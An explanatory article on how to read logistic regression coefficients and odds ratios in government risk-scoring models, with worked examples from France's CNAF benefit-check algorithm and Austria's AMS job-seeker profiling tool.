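# Logistic regression coefficients as explanations of government predictive models, and their limits

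## What is a logistic regression score, and why do governments use one?

Logistic regression is a statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower defaults, a patient falls ill or a benefit payment is wrong. The model multiplies each fact about a case by a fixed weight, called a coefficient, then adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Because each fact has its own visible coefficient, some public agencies that score people prefer this method to more complicated ones and publish the coefficients as the explanation of the model.

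In January 2026, France's national family allowance fund, CNAF (Caisse nationale des allocations familiales), published the weights of the model that helps it choose which benefit households to check. They appear in a table at the end of a technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026). Next to each weight is the share of sampled households in that category that had received a large overpayment. Few agencies publish both figures, and together they let a reader check what a coefficient can and cannot explain.

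### From variables to a probability

An agency that wants such a model first chooses a target, the outcome that the model is to predict. It gathers past cases in which it knows whether the outcome occurred, together with the variables it holds on each case, such as income or the ages of the children. A fitting procedure, usually maximum likelihood estimation, then searches for the coefficients that would have made the observed outcomes most probable. After that the coefficients stay put, and scoring a new case takes one sum:

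raw score = intercept + (coefficient₁ × variable₁) + (coefficient₂ × variable₂) + …

The intercept is the same for everyone and equals the raw score of a case whose variables are all zero. Many facts in an administrative file are categories rather than quantities, so the model uses dummy variables, each of which is 1 if the case belongs to a category and 0 if it does not. One category of each variable usually has no dummy and serves as the reference for the others.

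A raw score can be any number, negative or positive, so it cannot yet be a probability. The logistic function brings it into range:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−raw score))

Here e is the constant 2.718… The curve is shaped like a stretched S. A raw score of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −2 gives 12%, and +2 gives 88%. Beyond about 5 in either direction, the curve is nearly flat. *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, which covers Lighthouse Reports' work with the newspaper Le Monde on the code of earlier CNAF models, reports that raw scores could range from −12.89 to 9.83. At those extremes, the probability is practically 0 or 1.

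Coefficients are easier to interpret in terms of odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or one to four; 50% means odds of 1. Putting the logistic formula into this definition gives a simple result:

p/(1−p) = e^(raw score), and therefore raw score = ln(p/(1−p))

The raw score is thus the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. Adding a coefficient b to it multiplies the odds by e^b, called the odds ratio, whatever the values of the other variables. A coefficient of 0 gives an odds ratio of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. Positive coefficients give ratios above 1, and negative ones give ratios below 1. CNAF's note lists odds ratios and its published programs contain the coefficients, but the two are equivalent apart from rounding. The odds ratio multiplies the odds, however, and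 not the probability.

Some agencies turn the probability into a decision by setting a cut-off and treating everyone above it differently from everyone below. Others sort the cases by probability and start with the highest. Sorting requires less of the model because only the order matters. The logistic function never reverses the order of two raw scores, and the intercept cannot affect the order because it is the same for everyone. The intercept matters a great deal, however, when an agency sets a cut-off at a stated probability.

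### One household, scored by hand

In CNAF's table, households that received on average more than 250 euros a month of in-work benefit (prime d'activité, a supplement for people with low earnings) over the past year have an odds ratio of 2.7. Another variable records whether child support appears in the quarterly income declarations that recipients of certain benefits must file. The odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declared child support and for those that declared none, compared with households to which the question did not apply. In practice, the 1.9 therefore applies to any household that files quarterly declarations.

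The table does not list an intercept, so this example uses an invented value of −2. All the resulting probabilities are therefore invented too.

| Step | Raw score | Odds | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only (invented) | −2.00 | 0.135 | 12% |
| Files quarterly declarations: odds × 1.9 | −1.36 | 0.257 | 20% |
| In-work benefit above 250 euros: odds × 2.7 | −0.36 | 0.694 | 41% |

In the raw-score column, the same steps add 0.64 (the natural logarithm of 1.9) and 0.99 (the natural logarithm of 2.7). In either order, the household's odds end up about 5.1 times what they were at the start.

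In the real model, this household would also get an odds ratio of at least 1.5 for receiving more than 200 euros a month in benefits overall, because it receives more than 250 euros in in-work benefit alone. That would take the example to 51%. The household also couldn't have the odds ratio of 2.7 for in-work benefit without the 1.9 for quarterly declarations, because the benefit requires those declarations. The formula treats each variable separately, but in actual files the variables occur together.

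### The French system

Each month, CNAF's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households, and the model scores all of them. The rules are complicated and the amounts depend largely on what recipients declare about their income, work, family and housing, so some households are paid too much and others too little. The model looks only for overpayments that total at least 600 euros and last at least six months. CNAF justifies targeting overpayments on the grounds that, without intervention, 60% of them remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 10% of underpayments. The six-month minimum excludes errors that would be corrected without a check. The definition covers both intentional and unintentional errors, and 7% of the checks that the model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud.

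CNAF fitted the coefficients to 12,000 files from its 2022 and 2023 surveys, for which inspectors check a random sample of 6,000 files a year. Of the 12,000 files, 18% were in the target. The random sampling is a strength because, if inspectors had picked the files that looked suspicious, the coefficients would partly have described the inspectors' habits.

The version in use since January 2026 replaced one that CNAF built in 2018 and introduced in late 2019. It combines two models because France has since begun to pre-fill income declarations with data from employers and social security bodies, which should remove many errors. Model 1 has 17 variables and covers the months before pre-filling, while model 2 has 11 and covers the months after. CNAF weights the two scores by the number of months each covers in the past 24, or since the file was opened if that is more recent. In most of the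 country, where pre-filling began in March 2025, a score from the start of January 2026 weighted model 1 by fourteen months and model 2 by ten. By early December 2026 the weights were three and twenty-one months, and from March 2027 model 1 no longer counts. The calculation above would therefore give only part of the example household's final score. Model 2 has no child-support variable, and its odds ratio for the same level of in-work benefit is 2.6. An average of two risk scores does not follow the logistic formula, so neither column of odds ratios gives the exact factor for the final score.

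In 2024, the scores prompted 166,000 checks, all under the older model. That is less than 1% of the 31.5 million checks that CNAF counts for the year, but 92% of that total were automatic corrections from data exchanges with other bodies. The model prompted 46% of in-person visits and interviews, the most intrusive kind of check.

Inspectors receive a list of files in descending order of score. They sometimes depart from it, for instance to plan an efficient round of visits. After a visit, a minimum interval must pass before a household's score can prompt another. It is less clear how closely inspectors follow the list. According to the minutes of an ethics committee working group, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025), inspectors check the top 1% of scores almost exhaustively, yet 37% of files with a score of 0.9 or more go unchecked for twelve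 months. Both can be true if many files outside the top 1% also score 0.9 or more. For its analysis of the earlier system, Lighthouse Reports used a cut-off of 0.6 because 89% of the households that the model had flagged scored at least that much.

### Why this method

The argument for any kind of scoring is that staff are limited. CNAF cannot examine every file, and it argues that a score directs its inspectors to those where large overpayments are most likely. Some evidence supports this. In CNAF figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained, 35% of the households flagged since 2019 had to repay something, while about 15% of random checks in the 2016 and 2017 surveys found that the recipient owed money. The periods differ, so the comparison is rough.

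In CNAF's press kit *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), Lucie Gonzalez, the fund's director of statistics, says it chose logistic regression because the method is readable and explainable, with coefficients that show the impact of each variable. The technical note adds that the method needs little computing power. CNAF also freezes the model for several years instead of refitting it on the results of its own checks, to avoid a loop in which past targeting shapes future targeting. An agency could do the same with a far more opaque model. Logistic regression lets an agency publish a table with one coefficient beside each entry, such as "in-work benefit above 250 euros", whereas a model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no single number to put there.

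The claim also matters legally, because CNAF cites the explainable method as one reason the system is an appropriate means to a legitimate end, the standard in French anti-discrimination law. The *Mémoire en observations* (2026) from the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net is part of a challenge to the system before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNAF released the source code on 15 January 2026, having earlier refused to disclose the code of the model in use, according to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026).

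In October 2018, Austria's public employment service, the AMS, announced a similar tool for sorting job seekers into three groups. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reconstructs it from technical and policy documents. It, too, was a logistic regression on yes-or-no variables, with coefficients that add up to a score, but it predicted a welcome outcome, finding work, and the AMS used explicit cut-offs. Job seekers with a probability of at least 66% of finding 90 days of unsubsidised work within seven months went into group A. Those with a probability of 25% or less of finding 180 days within two years went into group C. Everyone else went into group B, on which the AMS meant to concentrate its expensive training programmes. A difference of one percentage point could therefore change the help a person received. The tool consisted of 96 models, one for each combination of two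 time horizons, four populations and twelve points in a spell of unemployment, and the developer published the coefficients of only some of them. One published coefficient, −0.14 for women (an odds ratio of 0.87), set off a public controversy.

### Three questions about a coefficient

Gonzalez's phrase "the impact of each variable" can refer to how the model uses a variable to compute the score, how the outcome differs between groups of people, or what would change the outcome. A decision-maker reading the table may want to know any of these.

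The row for in-work benefit above 250 euros a month describes the model's computation exactly. In model 1, the odds for a household that receives this much are 2.7 times those for an otherwise identical household that receives no in-work benefit. This follows from how the model is built, so it would be true even if CNAF had fitted the model badly or on the wrong data.

Another column shows that 42% of the sampled households at this level of in-work benefit were in the target, compared with 11% of those that received none. These are raw rates, with no other variables held fixed, and they give an odds ratio of about 5.9. The model's figure of 2.7 is smaller because households with a lot of in-work benefit also differ from the rest in other ways that the model counts separately, such as filing quarterly declarations. An official who wants to know how common large overpayments are in this group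 should use the 42% rather than the 2.7.

The hardest of the three questions is what would change the outcome, and it cannot be answered from either column. CNAF comments beside the figures that in-work benefit requires frequent declarations of many kinds of income, that recipients misunderstand what to declare, and that the larger the benefit, the larger any overpayment. These explanations are all plausible, but they imply different remedies. Simpler forms would help if recipients are confused by the current ones. But if the cause is the size of the benefit, more errors will exceed the 600-euro threshold however clear the forms are. Unstable earnings could also produce the same 2.7, because they lead people to claim this benefit and make their income harder to declare. CNAF plans to use the model both to choose files and in a programme to prevent overpayments, and for the programme it needs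 to know what causes them.

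## What does the size of a coefficient say about a person's probability?

CNAF's odds ratio of 2.7 for more than 250 euros a month of in-work benefit is exact only for odds. How much the same benefit adds to a household's probability depends on everything else in the file. A household that would otherwise score 5% rises to 12%, one at 40% rises to 64%, and one at 90% rises to 96%. The raw score increases by 0.99 each time, while the probability increases by 7, 24 and 6 percentage points.

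In logistic regression, a variable changes the probability most when the outcome could go either way. Voas and Watt (2024), in *The odds are it's wrong*, illustrate this with home advantage in football. Playing at home may help Liverpool a good deal against an equally strong side, but it makes little difference against amateurs, whom Liverpool would beat anywhere.

Lighthouse Reports faced this problem when it analysed the CNAF model of 2014–2020. It compared traits by their effect on the raw score, which is the same for every household, and used the risk score only to see how close a household came to the cut-off of 0.6. In one of its examples, a household with a risk score of 0.52 crosses the cut-off only because it last emailed CNAF three or four months ago. Getting from 0.52 to 0.6 takes a coefficient of about 0.33. The same coefficient would raise a risk score of 0.10 to just 0.13.

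### The slope of the curve

A little calculus gives the size of the effect at any point. Write z for the raw score and p for the probability. Differentiating the logistic function gives:

dp/dz = e^(−z) / (1 + e^(−z))² = p(1 − p)

One more unit of a variable with coefficient β adds β to z, so the probability changes at the rate:

slope = β · p · (1 − p)

The product p(1 − p) equals 1/4 − (p − 1/2)², so it peaks at 0.25 when p = 0.5. It is 0.16 at 20% or 80%, and below 0.05 at 5% or 95%. Because the product never exceeds 0.25, the slope is never steeper than β/4. Under this divide-by-four rule, a one-unit change in the variable can change the probability by at most a quarter of the coefficient.

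By this rule, the published coefficient of −0.14 for women in the disputed Austrian model could lower a woman's probability of finding work by at most 3.5 percentage points, compared with an otherwise identical man. This small difference can matter near a cut-off. In a model with this coefficient, a man with a probability of 68% is above the 66% needed for group A, while a woman whose file is otherwise the same has 65% and goes into group B.

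The slope is a poor guide to the effect of larger changes because it varies with the probability. In an example from Voas and Watt, 68% of students pass a course and each extra weekly hour of study has an odds ratio of 1.2, which is a coefficient of 0.18. The slope at 68% is 0.18 × 0.68 × 0.32, or about 4 percentage points an hour. One extra hour raises the probability to 72%, as the slope predicts, but five raise it to 84% and ten to 93%. Adding 4 points for each of the ten hours would give 108%. The odds ratio grows to 6.2 over the same ten hours, so a reader who sees only odds ratios would miss the diminishing returns.

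An agency that wants a single figure for a whole population can use the average marginal effect. *Le modèle Logit* (Afsa, 2016), a working paper from the French statistics institute Insee, explains how to calculate it. For a dummy variable, the analyst computes each person's probability with the dummy at 1 and at 0, leaving their other variables unchanged, and averages the differences. For a quantity such as age, the analyst computes how steeply each person's probability changes with age and averages those slopes.

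Suppose three people have probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% without some characteristic whose odds ratio is 2. With it, their probabilities are 18%, 67% and 95%, so they gain 8, 17 and 5 points, an average of 10. A common shortcut is to do the calculation once, for a person with average values. Here the average raw score is 0, so the average person starts at 50% and gains 17 points. Afsa prefers averaging over real people because the curve isn't a straight line, and adds that the average person is a fiction because, in a sample that is 40% female, this person's sex has the value 0.4.

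Neither of CNAF's tables includes average marginal effects, but their size can be bounded. The average of p(1 − p) over a population equals m(1 − m) minus the variance of the probabilities, where m is their mean. In a maximum likelihood fit with an intercept, the mean predicted probability equals the share of outcomes in the sample, which was 18% for the 2026 model. The average slope on that sample is therefore at most 0.18 × 0.82, or 0.148, times the coefficient. This means the average effect of a small coefficient in CNAF's 2026 table is roughly the coefficient divided by about seven or more, instead of four.

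### CNAF's "risk multiplier"

For its older model, CNAF published a table of variables, *Modèle DMDE 2018*, which also labels its column of odds ratios "multiplicateur de risque" (risk multiplier). A note below the table gives the example of couples without children, whose odds ratio is 1.6 relative to couples with children. CNAF writes that, all else being equal, the probability of being in the model's target is 1.6 times as high for the childless couple.

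In fact, the odds are 1.6 times as high, not the probability. In CNAF's sample, 6.6% of couples with children were in the target, or odds of 0.0707. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of 0.113 and a probability of 10.2%. That is 1.54 times 6.6%, so CNAF's wording is only slightly wrong at this starting point. From a starting probability of 50%, however, the odds rise from 1 to 1.6 and the probability rises to 61.5%, only 1.23 times as high.

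The general formula for the ratio of the two probabilities, which statisticians call the risk ratio, is:

probability ratio = OR / (1 − p + OR × p)

Here OR is the odds ratio and p is the probability without the characteristic. When p is close to 0, the denominator is close to 1 and the two ratios are nearly equal. As p approaches 1, the probability ratio shrinks towards 1, however large the odds ratio. The table below applies the formula to childless couples and to households with a litigation case in the past twelve months, which have the largest odds ratio that CNAF lists for the 2018 model (3.3).

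| Probability without the characteristic | With an odds ratio of 1.6 | With an odds ratio of 3.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% | 10.2% (1.54 times) | 18.9% (2.87 times) |
| 20% | 28.6% (1.43 times) | 45.2% (2.26 times) |
| 30% | 40.7% (1.36 times) | 58.6% (1.95 times) |
| 50% | 61.5% (1.23 times) | 76.7% (1.53 times) |
| 80% | 86.5% (1.08 times) | 93.0% (1.16 times) |

As a literal multiplier of probability, 3.3 would turn 30% into 99% and 50% into 165%.

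The 10.2% is an approximation. It comes from applying the odds ratio to the actual rate in the reference group, a shortcut that Voas and Watt recommend to students, though they acknowledge that some statisticians reject it as biased. Couples with children don't all have a probability of 6.6%, and the probability ratio is smaller for those with higher probabilities, so the true average would be a little below 10.2%. The actual rate among childless couples was 16.3%, because they also differ from couples with children on other variables in the model.

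CNAF's reading is most misleading for the households that its inspectors are most likely to visit. Most households that the 2018 model flagged scored at least 0.6. A childless couple that scored 0.6 would have scored 0.48 if it had children and was otherwise identical, so having no children made its score 1.24 times as high. For a childless couple that scored 0.9, the score with children would have been 0.85, and the ratio is only 1.06. If an official told this second couple that having no children had multiplied its risk by 1.6, the explanation would be badly wrong, even though the score would be correct.

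The variable may still matter for such a couple. Inspectors work from a ranked list, and a characteristic with an odds ratio of 1.6 adds 0.47 to a household's raw score wherever it is on the list. Near the top, a gain of five percentage points might move a household past many others into the 1% of files that inspectors check almost exhaustively, while a gain of twelve points in the middle might not change its chance of a check. A variable's effect on the chance of a check is separate from its effect on the probability of an overpayment, and depends on how many other households have similar scores.

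CNAF made the same mistake in its January 2026 note. One variable in model 2 identifies recipients who corrected their pre-filled income downwards by more than 150 euros a month on average, in at least two quarterly declarations, when no specialist unit had verified the change. CNAF writes that their risk score will rise by a factor of 2.9, but 2.9 is the odds ratio. A model 2 score of 50% would rise to 74%, a factor of 1.49. The final score would rise by less because model 1 does not contain this variable. In January 2026, model 2 had a weight of ten months in 24, so a household at 50% on both models would have risen to about 60%, a factor of 1.2. The label "multiplicateur de risque" also still appears in one part of the 2026 table.

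Most of CNAF's other comments avoid this error because they mention only whether a variable raises or lowers the risk. One of the main legal arguments against the system also avoids it, because it depends only on the direction of the effect. La Quadrature du Net contends that CNAF discriminates directly whenever a protected characteristic has an odds ratio above 1, since the characteristic then increases the score.

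### Whether to use odds ratios at all

Researchers often make the same mistake as CNAF. Brian Chu, Michael Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Effect size reporting among prominent health journals*, sampled 400 articles that used odds ratios, 100 from each of four journals. Only 94 articles described the size of an effect in words, and 54 of those (57%) got it wrong, mostly by treating an odds ratio as a probability ratio. One article described households that had learned about chickens at a seminar as "8.3 times more likely" to know of a vaccine. But 78% of the other households already knew of it, and the real ratio was about 1.24. The study's criteria made no exception for rare outcomes, for which the two ratios are almost equal, so some of the 54 errors were probably harmless.

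Voas and Watt found the confusion in textbooks too. The first edition of *Statistics at Square Two* misinterpreted odds ratios in two worked examples, just after explaining that they are not ratios of probabilities. The second edition corrected only one.

Without a starting probability, an odds ratio is compatible with very different pairs of probabilities. Norton, Dowd and Maciejewski (2018), in *Odds Ratios*, a guide for readers of the medical journal JAMA, show that a ratio of 2 could mean probabilities of 1% and 0.5%, 50% and 33%, or 80% and 67%. They also note that an odds ratio can change when the analyst adds other variables to the model.

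Some statisticians nevertheless want medicine to use odds ratios more. Doi and colleagues, in *The Odds Ratio is "portable" across baseline risk* (2022), call the possible misreading trivial compared with a defect of the probability ratio, which cannot stay the same across groups with different starting risks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on combining clinical trials, restates the reason, which is that the probability ratio has an upper bound. A characteristic can double any odds, but it cannot double a probability of 60%, because the result would exceed 100%.

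Another advantage of the odds ratio is that it turns into its inverse if the analyst counts failures instead of successes, as Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) point out in *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*. The Austrian odds ratio of 0.87 for women finding work is the same result as one of 1.15 for not finding it. Probability ratios lack this symmetry. If the man has a 68% chance of finding work and the woman has a 65% chance, she is about 5% less likely than he is to find work and about 10% more likely not to.

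Odds ratios also stay the same when a sample contains too many cases of the outcome. In an invented example from Afsa, 10 of 100 smokers and 10 of 200 non-smokers have cancer, which gives a probability ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.1. If the researcher then recruits six times as many cancer patients at random, the figures become 60 of 150 and 60 of 250. The probability ratio falls to 1.67, but the odds ratio is still 2.1. An agency could therefore study a rare kind of fraud with a sample that includes a disproportionate number of known cases. Its coefficients would remain valid if it drew both groups at random, but it would have to correct the intercept before treating the scores as probabilities.

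Critics dispute the claim that odds ratios are portable. Xiao, Haitao Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Odds Ratios are far from "portable"*, call the reasoning circular because Doi and colleagues assume a model in which the odds ratio is constant and then show that it is constant in that model. Xiao and colleagues compared the odds ratio and the probability ratio with the starting risk in 20,198 medical meta-analyses and found that neither was portable everywhere. Colnet and colleagues give an example in which the probability ratio does better. A blood pressure treatment cut the risk of stroke by 40% both in patients who started at 20% and in those who started at 1.5%, so the probability ratio was 0.60 in both groups, while the odds ratio was 0.55 in the first and 0.60 in the second.

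Both sides have a point about an agency's score. CNAF's odds ratio of 1.6 applies to every childless couple because the formula contains nothing that would let it vary, so the odds ratio is the natural way to describe the computation. Only data can show whether actual overpayments follow the same pattern. Having no children might go with higher odds among poor couples and make no difference among better-off ones. The fitted 1.6 would then fall between the correct values for the two groups and be wrong for both, and it would be constant only because of how the model is built. Doi and colleagues agree with the other side that the final result should be converted into probabilities for interpretation, and they supply software for doing so.

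### Euros, thousands of euros and standard deviations

CNAF divides amounts of money into bands, so its odds ratios compare one band with another. Many models use the amount itself, so the size of the coefficient depends on the unit. If a model has a coefficient of 0.004 for each euro of monthly in-work benefit, the odds ratio is 1.004, which looks negligible. But an extra 250 euros raises the raw score by 1, which gives an odds ratio of 2.7, the same as CNAF's figure for its top band. If the analyst records the benefit in thousands of euros, the coefficient becomes 4 and the odds ratio 54.6. The model is the same in all three cases, and so is every household's score. Making the unit k times as large multiplies the coefficient by k and raises the odds ratio to the power k.

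A coefficient for a quantity is meaningless without the quantity's unit, and the useful unit is a difference that occurs between real people. Some variables have no natural unit. Afsa's example is a school mark, where the effect of one extra point depends on whether the teacher marks out of 10 or 20. Since marks are used to rank pupils, he suggests grouping pupils by rank, such as into quarters of the class.

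Another solution is to standardise each variable by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values spread. Each coefficient then refers to a change of one standard deviation, whether the variable was in euros, years or months. This allows comparisons between variables, but each coefficient now depends on the variable's spread in the sample as well as its weight in the model. If the benefit in the imaginary model has a standard deviation of 90 euros, its standardised coefficient is 0.36. In a region where the standard deviation is 120 euros, it would be 0.48, although an extra euro has the same effect on the score. An official who wants to know what another 100 euros does to a household's score has to convert the coefficient back to euros.

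The standardised coefficient of a dummy variable describes a change that cannot happen. The standard deviation of a dummy is √(q(1 − q)), where q is the share of cases that have the characteristic. In CNAF's 2018 sample, 0.8% of households had a recent litigation case, so the standard deviation is 0.089. Standardising reduces the coefficient from 1.19 (the logarithm of 3.3) to 0.11, an odds ratio of 1.11. That odds ratio is for an increase of 0.089 in the dummy, but the dummy can only be 0 or 1, and those values are 11 standard deviations apart.

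Standardising can even reverse the order of two variables. Households whose main claimant was economically inactive had an odds ratio of only 1.4 in the same model, but they made up 18% of the sample. Their standardised coefficient is 0.13, slightly more than the 0.11 for litigation. Standardised coefficients may be relevant to which variable spreads out the scores more across the population. The unstandardised figures are more useful for a single household, because they show that a litigation case multiplies its odds by 3.3 and an inactive claimant by 1.4.

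## How should the coefficient of a category be read?

The coefficient of −0.14 for women in the Austrian job-seeker model compares women with men. The AMS could instead have given men a coefficient of +0.14, given women none and lowered the intercept by 0.14. Every job seeker would have kept the same probability, but the public might then have argued about a bonus for men instead of a deduction for women. An analyst has to choose a reference category for every categorical variable. When a variable has more than two categories, changing the reference category can reverse the signs of most of its coefficients.

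### Why one category has no coefficient

One-hot encoding turns a categorical variable into one dummy for each category. CNAF's table for the 2018 model lists six family statuses. Every household has exactly one of them, so the six dummies always add up to 1, and the intercept also counts once for everyone. An analyst can therefore add any number c to all six coefficients, subtract c from the intercept, and get the same raw score for every household:

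(intercept − c) + (coefficient + c) = intercept + coefficient

In the dummy variable trap, infinitely many sets of coefficients tie for the best fit to the data, so maximum likelihood does not give a unique solution. *Bayesian shrinkage priors subject to linear constraints* (2025) illustrates this with gender, where the value of one dummy determines the other.

One extra condition on the coefficients removes the ambiguity, and *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) shows how different conditions lead to the different coding schemes in common use. The usual condition is that one category's coefficient is 0, which amounts to leaving out its dummy. That category becomes the reference, and the others follow from it:

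coefficient of a category = raw score in that category − raw score in the reference category, with all other variables equal

Each coefficient compares one category with the reference category, although a table prints it beside only the first. To compare two non-reference categories, a reader can subtract one coefficient from the other or divide one odds ratio by the other. In the 2018 model, single women have an odds ratio of 1.2 and single men 1.1, both relative to couples with children. A single woman's odds are therefore about 1.09 times those of an otherwise identical single man.

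The reference category has an odds ratio of 1 by construction, whatever its level of risk. CNAF's ethics working group overlooked this when it discussed a 2026 variable on the employment of the main claimant and partner. The variable's reference is a mixed category, "other situation", which includes nearly all lone parents. According to CNAF's minutes, this category has no raised or lowered risk because its odds ratio is 1. But couples in which both partners work have an odds ratio of 0.8 relative to this category, so a household in "other situation" has 1.25 times the odds of an otherwise identical two-earner couple.

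The choice of reference categories also determines what the intercept means. The intercept is the raw score of a household in the reference category of every variable, and such a household need not be typical. In model 1 of the 2026 system, this household has no income, receives less than 200 euros a month in benefits and has no child old enough to work.

### Changing the reference

CNAF used couples with children as the reference category for family status. To use lone parents instead, a reader divides all six odds ratios by 1.7, the odds ratio for lone parents. The table's second and third columns of odds ratios use averages instead of a reference category, as explained below.

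| Family status (share of sample) | CNAF's odds ratio | Against lone parents | Against the simple average | Against the weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple with children (38.1%) | 1 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Childless couple (4.5%) | 1.6 | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| Couple, partner absent from home (0.4%) | 2.3 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 1.93 |
| Single woman (19.0%) | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| Single man (19.6%) | 1.1 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
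| Lone parent (18.4%) | 1.7 | 1 | 1.20 | 1.43 |

In CNAF's version, no family status lowers the score. With lone parents as the reference instead, the coefficients of childless couples, single women and single men change from positive to negative, and only the coefficient of households with an absent partner stays positive. The ratio between any two rows is the same in every column, apart from rounding.

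The predictions do not change either. Suppose all the other variables and the intercept bring a household's raw score to −3 in CNAF's version. Being a lone parent adds 0.53 (the logarithm of 1.7), which gives a raw score of −2.47 and a probability of 7.8%. After the change of reference, the starting point is −2.47 and being a lone parent adds nothing. Being a couple with children subtracts 0.53, which returns the score to −3 and the probability to 4.7%, as before.

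This weakens any argument that depends on whether an odds ratio is above 1, such as La Quadrature du Net's proposed test for direct discrimination. For single women in the 2018 model, the result would depend on which category CNAF had left out. The legal definition that the group cites is more precise, because it requires that someone be treated less favourably than another person in a comparable situation. Compared this way, a single woman received a higher score from the 2018 model than an otherwise identical couple with children and a lower score than an otherwise identical lone parent, and both comparisons hold under any coding.

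Software often chooses the reference category by default. *JointAI* (2019), a guide to a package for the statistical program R, explains that the package uses the first category unless the user asks for the last, the largest or a named one. CNAF's choices for the 2018 model follow no single rule. The reference for family type is couples with children, the largest group, but the reference for time since a household's last change of address is "0 months", which covers only 1.5% of the sample. The other three address categories have odds ratios of 1.2, 1.6 and 1.3, so a reader could conclude that address history raises the risk of 98.5% of households. If the reference were instead 14 to 50 months, the category with the odds ratio of 1.6, the other odds ratios would be 0.63, 0.75 and 0.81, and address history would appear to lower risk or leave it unchanged.

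The table's layout makes some reference categories hard to find. Several rows, such as the one for households with zero quarterly income, have no odds ratio. These rows are the reference categories, with an implied odds ratio of 1. For many yes-or-no variables, CNAF prints only the "yes" row.

### Significance tests change too

A coefficient is statistically significant if it is further from 0 than chance would easily explain. For a dummy variable, a coefficient of 0 means no difference from the reference category, so changing the reference category changes which difference is tested.

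CNAF's tables contain no standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each coefficient, but a reader can estimate them roughly from the number of files. For two groups, the standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is approximately:

√(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

In one group, a and b are the numbers of files inside and outside the target, and c and d are the same numbers for the other group. The formula leaves out the other variables in the model, which usually make the true standard error somewhat larger. The following figures also assume that the 2018 sample contained 12,000 files, as the 2026 sample did.

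When couples with children are the reference, the coefficient for single men is 0.10, only 1.1 standard errors from 0, so the usual test would find no significant difference. The coefficient for childless couples is 0.47, or 3.6 standard errors from 0, which is clearly significant. When lone parents are the reference, the coefficient for single men is significant, at 5.2 standard errors below 0, and the one for childless couples is not, at only half a standard error below 0. Halving the number of files would not change these conclusions.

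An analyst who simplifies a model by removing insignificant dummies will therefore get different models depending on the reference. Removing a dummy merges its category with the reference, so one analyst would treat single men like couples with children, and another would treat childless couples like lone parents. These models would give some households different scores. To decide whether family status belongs in the model, the analyst should test its five coefficients jointly. The result of that test does not depend on which category is the reference.

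### Comparing each category with an average

Effect coding avoids a reference category by requiring a variable's coefficients to add up to zero. Each coefficient then measures how far its category is from the average of the categories. For CNAF's family statuses, the logarithms of the published odds ratios average 0.35, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.42. Dividing each published odds ratio by 1.42 gives the "simple average" column in the table.

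*Bayesian shrinkage priors subject to linear constraints* prefers this coding, particularly when no category is a natural reference, and describes the intercept as the population average. That description fits only if the categories are about the same size. Households with an absent partner make up 0.4% of CNAF's sample but count for a sixth of the simple average. They pull it upwards, so single women appear well below average, at 0.84.

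The alternative is to compare each category with the average of all categories, weighted by their shares of the sample. *Facilitating heterogeneous effect estimation via statistically efficient categorical modifiers* (2024) advocates this method, which it calls abundance-based constraints, and lists equity among its benefits because no group has to serve as the reference. *Priors and parameterizations for Bayesian regression with categorical variables and interactions* (2026) extends the method to models in which the effect of one category depends on another. For CNAF, the weighted average corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.19, and single women are very close to that average, with an odds ratio of 1.01 relative to it.

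This comparison with the average is probably the closest to what people imagine when they read that a category "raises the risk". But the average is of raw scores rather than probabilities, so an odds ratio of 1 does not mean that a household has the average probability. The figures also depend on the make-up of the sample. If the share of lone parents rose by ten percentage points and the share of couples with children fell by the same amount, the figure for single women would fall from 1.01 to 0.95, even if the model scored every household as before.

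### A dummy for every category, with a penalty

Machine-learning software often keeps all the dummies and adds a penalty for large coefficients, which makes the solution unique or nearly so. Fitting then becomes a trade-off between matching the data and keeping the coefficients small. A ridge penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients, and a lasso penalty to the sum of their absolute values. The penalty normally excludes the intercept.

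CNAF's note does not mention a penalty, and its tables have ordinary reference categories. But a reader who receives a table with a coefficient for every category, and no reference, needs to know how zero is set. Given the redundancy described above, adding the same amount c to all of a variable's coefficients does not change the fit if the intercept absorbs the shift, so the procedure uses the c that makes the penalty smallest.

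- With ridge, it minimises the sum of (coefficient − c)². The best c is the mean, so the final coefficients add up to zero, as they do in effect coding.
- With lasso, it minimises the sum of |coefficient − c|. The best c is the median, so the category in the middle gets a coefficient of zero.

Without the small absent-partner group, CNAF's 2018 model would have five family statuses, with the coefficient for single women in the middle. A light lasso penalty would set that coefficient to 0, leaving couples with children and single men with negative coefficients and childless couples and lone parents with positive ones. The 0 would only place single women between the other groups, though a reader might take it to mean that being a single woman does not matter to the score. With all six statuses, single women and childless couples are both in the middle, and any zero point between them gives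 the same total penalty, so the lasso does not quite remove the ambiguity about where zero lies.

These rules hold if the software penalises the dummies without standardising them. *Sparse Regression with Multi-type Regularized Feature Modeling* (2018) recommends standardising them first, so that the penalty treats all coefficients fairly. With ridge, the coefficients then add up to zero only after each is multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the category's share of the sample. With lasso, zero is then a weighted median of the coefficients.

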